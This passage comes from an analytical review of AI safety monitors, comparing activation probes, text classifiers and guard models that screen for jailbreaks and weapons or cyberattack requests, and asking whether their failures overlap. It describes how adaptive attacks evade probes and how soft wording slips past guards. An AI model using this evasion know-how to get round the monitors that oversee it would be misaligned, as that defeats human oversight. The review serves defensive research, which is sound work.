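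The drop in successful attacks is more direct evidence that the detectors complement each other, but it doesn't prove that they miss different attacks. Averaging their scores can catch an attack that both miss if their false alarms fall on different chats. Suppose both have a threshold of 3, and an attack scores 2.5 on each. One harmless chat scores 3.5 on the probe and 0 on the classifier, and another scores the reverse. The average is 2.5 for the attack and 1.75 for each harmless chat, so a threshold of 2 on the average catches the attack and flags neither chat.

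Some of Anthropic's improvement could have come about this way. To find out, the researchers would need to set a threshold for each detector and count the attacks that both miss. The paper doesn't report that count.

The researchers tuned the weight α on the test data, which guarantees that a pair looks at least as good as its better member, since setting α to 0 or 1 uses one detector alone. This matters less than it may seem, because equal weights, which need no tuning, were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The researchers also tuned the weight for the two text classifiers, so that pair had the same advantage.

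False alarms raise a more serious doubt, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. If the probe partly detects dangerous subjects rather than dangerous requests, as Schwarz's narrowly trained probes did, adding it would stop more attacks involving those subjects but also interrupt more scientists. The paper doesn't give the combined detectors' false-alarm rate on scientific requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on interrupting more scientists.

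The source of the attacks could also favour the probe. The paper doesn't specify which defences the red-teamers faced when they wrote these exchanges. If they faced Anthropic's earlier text classifiers, they would have kept refining attacks that such classifiers miss, while nobody was trying to evade the probe. The probe would then seem to add more to a classifier than it would once attackers adapted to it.

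The comparison also depends on a small number of successful attacks. If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 got past the probe and fewer got past the best pair. Many of these attacks may be variations on one red-teamer's method, which would make the effective sample smaller.

### From the experiment to the production system

Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores on all traffic would take about as much computation as running the Haiku classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested a cascade like the one in Anthropic's production system, in which the Haiku classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe flags. On the red-team exchanges, the cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

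The production system weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against it. They found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade that used the smaller text classifier in place of the probe.

These counts are too small to show that the probe made the system harder to attack. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, the newer one would do at least this well by chance about half the time. The older cascade also protected a different model, Claude Opus 4. The older cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic and the newer system refused 0.050%, so the newer one may also have been stricter. Anthropic didn't have red-teamers attack the newer system without its probe, which would have isolated the probe's contribution.

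The saving in computation is much clearer. The newer system needs about an eighth as much as the older cascade.

### An earlier gain that came from false alarms

In a 2025 study of detectors that use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues had already found that a weak detector could improve a strong one, even without averaging. They trained probes and text classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. All the detectors read only the prompt. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers.

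The probe that used the highest running average was about as accurate as a text classifier 2% to 9% the size of the monitored model. The researchers then used each probe and small text classifier to screen prompts for their strongest classifier, a fine-tuned version of the largest model. For the same computation, the probes screened better than the small classifiers. The best combinations cut computation by a factor of more than ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

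Sometimes the cascade did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers attributed this to "uncorrelated errors", by which they meant mainly false alarms. This cascade flagged a prompt only if both detectors did, so at any threshold it couldn't catch an attack that the strong classifier missed. But it could remove some of the classifier's false alarms, which allows a lower threshold.

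Suppose the strong classifier catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, or 94% with 2% if its threshold is lowered. Suppose also that a probe screens prompts first, and sends the classifier 98% of the attacks it would catch but only half of the harmless prompts it would wrongly flag. With the lower threshold, the two together catch 92% of attacks with 1% false alarms, compared with the 90% that the classifier catches alone at that rate.

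The probe and the strong classifier in this study came from the same underlying model, so their errors can evidently differ even when neither draws on a better model. But the improvement was slight, and the paper doesn't attribute it to probes in particular. Another low-compute detector, a copy of the main model's last layer retrained to classify prompts, generally did better than the probes at screening when the compute budget allowed for it. A probe is also more accurate than a text classifier that uses the same amount of compute, so the comparison with small text classifiers doesn't show whether probes help because they are more accurate or because their errors are more independent.

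Cunningham and colleagues cautioned that the improvement might not hold against real attackers. If an attacker finds prompts that the probe reliably scores low, the strong classifier will never receive them.

### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues used a less strict cascade for their detectors of cyberattack requests. Gemini decides only the cases in the uncertain middle range, and the probe decides the rest.

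Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using only the selected probe (2.64%) or only Flash (2.04%). A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash already did better than Flash. Once the share of cases sent to Flash passed the level with the lowest error, sending more raised the error. The probe's verdicts on the cases where it was most confident were therefore better overall than Flash's, even though Flash was better on average. This is what one would expect if the two make different mistakes.

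However, the error bars overlap, so the cascade's lead over Flash could be due to chance. The group also found the best point by trying many limits on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one setting, but it still makes the cascade look somewhat better than it would on new data.

It is also unclear whether the cascade misses fewer attacks. According to the paper's introduction, the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the chart cited there shows the weighted error, which depends heavily on false alarms. Much of the improvement could therefore come from fewer false alarms, as in Anthropic's 2025 study.

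Google's result doesn't help settle the question about shared data either. Only the probe was trained for the task, which could explain why it and Flash complement each other. Google also didn't combine two text classifiers, such as Flash and Pro, so the experiment shows that a probe may add something, but not that it adds more than a second text classifier would.

### Tests on open models

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the closest test on open models, and its results are less encouraging. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model that is easy to jailbreak, including a guard model with 8 billion parameters and two linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search used full knowledge of how a particular safeguard worked to look for opening sentences that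 would get the request past it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then checked whether the same requests got past different safeguards. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which would produce overlap even between unrelated safeguards. To measure this, they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The correlation φ between the two runs was 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the measurement uncertainty.

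The safeguards did not fail independently, but the overlap in their failures may not come from anything they have in common. Differences in how easily the undefended model answered each request accounted for 71% of the correlation among safeguard pairs that did not include the guard model. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of uneven difficulty in software.

These correlations don't contradict Anthropic's, because they measure something different. The search produced a new prompt for each safeguard, so a request can count as getting past both the probe and the guard model even if no single prompt gets past both. Anthropic's detectors all scored the same exchanges. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish both of these measurements from an attack on the complete system, which is what a company faces. Estimates from testing the safeguards one at a time understated how often attacks on the complete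 system succeeded, and put its rate of false refusals at 60% when the measured rate was 83%.

The most worrying failure of probes is against attackers who adapt. The middle-layer probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the search's prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the harmless range. The guard model cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%, though a different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against it 19% of the time.

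A probe that blocks nothing doesn't improve on a guard model alone, however different the two are. Anthropic's probe should be harder to defeat, since it reads every layer of a much stronger model and outside attackers can't use its exact scores to guide a search for inputs that evade it. A company may also benefit if an attacker has to defeat two detectors at once. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that an attack on a probe for prompt injections halved the share of injections the probe caught but barely affected a text classifier.

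Probes and text classifiers can also share a weakness even when they are trained very differently. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that check whether a described action breaks a written rule. For example, the rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe data kept for 400 days. Removing the rule or replacing it with another did not change the accuracy of any guard model or activation probe, so their verdicts must have depended on the case alone.

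The guard models were trained on large labelled datasets, while the group's own probe needed only ten pairs of examples. Several of the guard models cannot take a rule as input, so their failure is unsurprising. But one that can take rules identified the right clause more than 90% of the time, and its verdict still barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

If a probe and a guard model both respond to the same features of a case rather than to the rule, they will wrongly flag the same permitted actions, and averaging their scores can't correct those errors. Checking compliance is a different task from detecting attacks, and Sadhu and colleagues didn't count how often the detectors were wrong on the same cases. Models that reasoned step by step avoided the problem, which suggests that adding a slower detector that reasons would help more with this kind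 of error than adding a second fast probe or guard model.

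## Do the published miss rates fit independent failures or shared gaps?

The published miss rates are evidence against independent failures, but they don't show how much the failures overlap. In Google's results, the best probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the most attacks in the same two sets, multi-turn conversations and stories. A separate study ran probes and text guards on the same requests and found that they usually shared more misses than they would if they failed independently. Retraining a text guard removed most of those misses, so at least some of them came from gaps in training data.

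### How many attacks could both detectors miss?

Kramár and colleagues published only separate miss rates for each detector, but these rates limit how many misses two detectors can share. The joint rates and correlations below are calculated from the group's published percentages, not reported by the group.

| Attack set | Selected probe misses | Flash misses | Fewest both could miss | Both miss if independent | Most both could miss |
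|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% | 0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% | 0% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 0% | 8.8% | 20.7% |

The limits on shared misses are too wide to show much about whether the two detectors fail independently. Both could have missed anywhere from 0 to 35 of the 259 multi-turn attacks, compared with about 9 expected if their failures were independent. Both could have missed up to 89 of the 431 stories, compared with about 38 expected under independence.

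The lower limit on shared misses rises above zero only when the two detectors' miss rates add up to more than 100%. On the 231 long attacks, the softmax attention probe missed 203 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 128, so both must have missed at least 100 of the same attacks, or 43.3%. If they failed independently, we would expect about 113 shared misses. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 229, so it must share at least 126 of Flash-Lite's 128 misses. That overlap isn't evidence for or against a common cause, because a probe that misses nearly every attack will share nearly all of any other detector's misses.

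Wrong labels can also make detectors seem to fail together. Kramár and colleagues suspect that their datasets contain some. If 13 of the multi-turn examples labeled as attacks were harmless and both detectors correctly let them through, the two would appear to share at least 13 misses, more than the 9 that independence predicts.

### Do the detectors do badly on the same kinds of attack?

The correlation between two detectors' miss rates across the five attack sets measures whether both do worse on the same kinds of attack. It is near 1 if the two miss rates rise and fall together from set to set, and negative if one tends to be higher where the other is lower.

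| Pair | Correlation of miss rates |
|---|---|
| Selected probe and Flash | 0.98 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts and Flash | 0.94 |
| Linear probe (highest running average) and Flash | 0.72 |
| Attention probe (softmax) and Flash | −0.06 |
| Linear probe (mean) and Flash | −0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.96 |
| Flash-Lite and Flash | 0.16 |
| Attention probe (softmax) and Flash-Lite | 0.97 |

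The linear probe that averages over all tokens is the worst built, and it looks the most independent of Flash. It fails on long prompts, which Flash handles well, so its correlation with Flash is below zero. Using the highest running average instead raises the correlation to 0.72. Training the attention probe on long prompts also raises its correlation with Flash, from −0.06 to 0.94. Once a probe handles long prompts, most of its remaining misses are on multi-turn attacks and stories, where Flash also does worst.

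The softmax attention probe resembles Flash-Lite, which also fails on long prompts. Flash-Lite and Flash are both text classifiers from the same model family, yet their correlation is only 0.16. On this measure, whether a detector can handle long prompts matters more than whether it uses activations or text.

A probe can have a low correlation with Flash and still be a poor choice to pair with it. If attacks came equally from the five sets and the detectors failed independently within each set, 6.3% of attacks would get past both the mean linear probe and Flash, while 2.7% would get past both the selected probe and Flash. The selected probe is the better choice because it misses far fewer attacks overall.

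The correlation of 0.98 also adds only 0.8 percentage points to the share of attacks that the selected probe and Flash both miss. With the same equal mix, the probe misses 16.5% of attacks and Flash misses 11.5%, so both would miss 1.9% if their failures were fully independent. Because they do badly on the same sets, this rises to 2.7% if their failures are independent within each set. But the overlap within each set is unknown, and the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 9.6%.

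These correlations also come from only five attack sets. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the sets, is 0.7 between the selected probe and Flash. If the two orders were unrelated, a value at least this high would occur by chance about one time in nine. Without the multi-turn attacks and stories, the pair's ordinary correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.37. Without the long attacks, the mean linear probe's correlation with Flash changes from −0.29 to 0.14, so its sign depends on a single set.

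The five sets aren't separate samples either, since the group made the jailbreaks and stories from its short attacks. A request that is hard to recognise could therefore raise the miss rate in all three of these sets. All the attacks concern cybersecurity, so the pattern may not hold for weapons or other kinds of misuse.

### How the threshold changes the comparison

In the group's main results, a miss counts one tenth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. In an appendix, it counts one fiftieth as much, which favours higher thresholds and therefore more misses. Flash has no threshold, so its results stay the same.

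| Attack set | Selected probe, main weighting | Selected probe, appendix weighting | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% |
| Stories | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

The probe misses half as many long attacks as Flash with the main weighting, but more than Flash with the other. Someone who had only one of these columns could conclude that long prompts are a weakness of text classifiers or of probes, depending on the column.

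It isn't clear which column gives the fairer comparison. The probe flags 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts with the appendix weighting and 0.7% with the main weighting, while Flash flags 0.25%, so the appendix weighting matches the two detectors more closely on ordinary traffic. But with that weighting the probe flags only 2% of harmless security questions, compared with 14% for Flash, so the detectors are poorly matched on those questions.

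The share of stories that both detectors would miss if they failed independently also rises, from 8.8% to 14.4%. The correlation between the selected probe and Flash stays at 0.98, because the probe's miss rate rises in every set and the order of the sets doesn't change. The mean linear probe's correlation with Flash changes from −0.29 to 0.10, another sign that its apparent independence is fragile.

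The two columns may differ in more than the threshold. The group trained each probe design from 100 random starts and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error, so a new weighting can select a different probe. This seems to have happened with the softmax attention probe, because it missed 2.40% of the jailbreaks with the main weighting but only 1.65% with the appendix weighting, and raising a single probe's threshold can't reduce its misses.

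Flash's miss rates also depend on its prompt, which a developer can change. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts on each Gemini model. These traded misses against false alarms much as changing a threshold does, and none reduced both compared with the original prompt.

Extreme thresholds can make overlap between safeguards' misses meaningless. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. An early-layer probe and a filter that looks for unlikely text had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts at its chosen threshold.

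### Shared misses, counted request by request

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran probes and text guards on the same requests and counted how many both monitors in each pair missed. Google's results lack this evidence.

Karne started with 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. For example, the indirect version of a request for help robbing an elderly woman asks how a character in a story might do it. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The main test uses the 344 requests for which a detector matters most, those that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly.

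The study compares four text guards with three detectors that use Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe and Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful or harmless prompts. Each detector's threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat. The text guards missed between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests, and the activation-based detectors missed between 259 and 270.

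Karne doesn't report the correlation φ between misses, but it follows from the counts.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Average φ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text guard and one activation-based detector | 12 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.51 |
| Two text guards | 6 | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.51 |
| Two activation-based detectors | 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

No pair shared fewer misses than independence predicts, although a few came very close. On average, the misses of a text guard and an activation-based detector overlapped less than those of two text guards. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a probe resembles a text classifier less than another text classifier does, but the difference here is small. The attention probe and Qwen3Guard, a text guard, had a φ of 0.51, as high as any pair of text guards.

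The averages understate how correlated the detectors are because they include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the text guards. When Karne reran it, 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed because its scores cluster near the threshold. These random changes weaken its correlation with every other detector. Without it, the average φ is 0.26 for pairs of a text guard and an activation-based detector, and 0.35 for pairs of text guards.

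Overlap also depends on the threshold in this study. Karne repeated the comparison with stricter thresholds, set so that each pair had a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. Fifteen of the 21 pairs then shared more misses than independence predicts. The excess for the attention probe and Qwen3Guard fell from about 35 requests to 19.

At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153 requests. Flagging a request when either of two detectors flagged it never did better, and the best pair missed 163. Averaging two detectors' scores helped only one pair, both of them text guards. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, averaging a probe with a classifier clearly helped. Anthropic's two detectors were about equally accurate, whereas every activation-based detector in Karne's study missed over 100 more requests than the best text guard.

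*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) compares text guards with a probe on a model that controls robots, and shows that the overlap in their misses can change greatly with wording. It uses 51 instructions at each level of directness. When the instructions only implied harm, Llama Guard 3 missed 94% and the probe missed 88%, so at least 82% must have got past both. When the wording was blunt, Llama Guard missed 8% and the probe still missed 84%, so at most 8% could have got past both. The two detectors share a weakness on implied harm, but only the probe is also weak on blunt instructions.

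### Do language models make the same mistakes?

More evidence is available on how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

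These percentages don't apply directly to detectors. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. A detector can give only one wrong answer on an attack, so two detectors that both miss it always agree. The relevant measure for detectors is how often both miss the same attack.

Studies of language models that judge other models' work come closer to measuring this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items and found an average φ of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The paper converts correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

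effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average φ)

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or random starts didn't remove the shared errors.

AI agents that carry out tasks also share failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed together on 36% of missions, while 15% would be expected if their failures were independent. Using models from different companies reduced the dependence, but it remained strong.

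A larger difference in design seems to reduce shared errors more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that label documents. Two generative language models were both wrong on 52% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong, while unrelated errors would give about 13%. For a generative model and RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model, the figure was 24%. RoBERTa is also a text classifier, so a company may be able to get much of the benefit of a different kind of detector without using activations. That would fit the possibility that Anthropic's two text classifiers were unusually alike.

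Other studies report little overlap, but they provide only limited evidence that misses are independent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that five models searching security logs produced 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. A log contains many harmless entries that a model could wrongly flag, so we would expect two models to rarely flag the same one by chance. The paper doesn't measure whether the models missed the same attacks.

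False alarms can be independent even when misses aren't. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors of AI-written text, built in different ways, on 1.77 million pages written by people. The detectors had 5,278 false alarms in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. But on text that did involve AI, their misses had a correlation of 0.27 in one dataset and 0.18 in another. For two versions of the same detector, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.56.

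*Theoria* (2026) reports that three differently designed systems for checking reasoning made mostly different errors. For each pair, the problems that both got wrong made up 14% to 36% of those that at least one got wrong. If two systems each got 10% of problems wrong independently, this overlap would be about 5%. The errors in *Theoria* may therefore overlap more than chance predicts, although they involve only 15 problems.

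### Which explanations fit?

The published miss rates fit full independence poorly. In Google's data, the selected probe's miss rates rise and fall with Flash's across the kinds of attack, which we would not expect if the two failed fully independently. Five sets are weak evidence, but Karne's counts are stronger because they come from the same requests. However, those counts cover one target model and only requests that the model answers in a softer form, so the overlap on other attacks could be larger or smaller.

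Readout faults explain the largest divergence in Google's results, which occurs on long prompts, and part of the selected probe's poor performance on stories. In both cases, changing only how a probe combines its token scores removed many of the misses but caused more false alarms.

The selected probe misses twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash does, perhaps because its training data had too few multi-turn examples. That shortage can't explain why Flash, which wasn't trained on that data, also misses a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones.

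Google's figures don't show whether the miss rates correlate because of a shared gap or because some attacks are harder to detect. The probe uses the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also the text classifier, so anything Flash understands poorly could affect both. But the selected probe's miss rates correlate almost as strongly with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.97, which suggests that the common problem isn't peculiar to Flash. It could come from something both Gemini models learned or from the attacks themselves.

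Karne's study identifies one cause of the shared misses and tests whether training removes it. The detectors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the guard's activations for indirect requests without changing the text. The guard then flagged all the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the figure to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness.

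Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others. Before training, it caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three versions raised it to 98%. After that training, the guard wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three versions to the training data cut that to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

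These results show that a training-data gap caused most of this guard's misses, since training on other examples of the same kind removed them. The same training also worked on Llama Guard 3. However, the retrained Qwen3Guard flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding words, up from 0.4%. Karne didn't retrain the probes, so it is unknown whether they would improve as much, or whether the misses left after retraining both detectors would still overlap.
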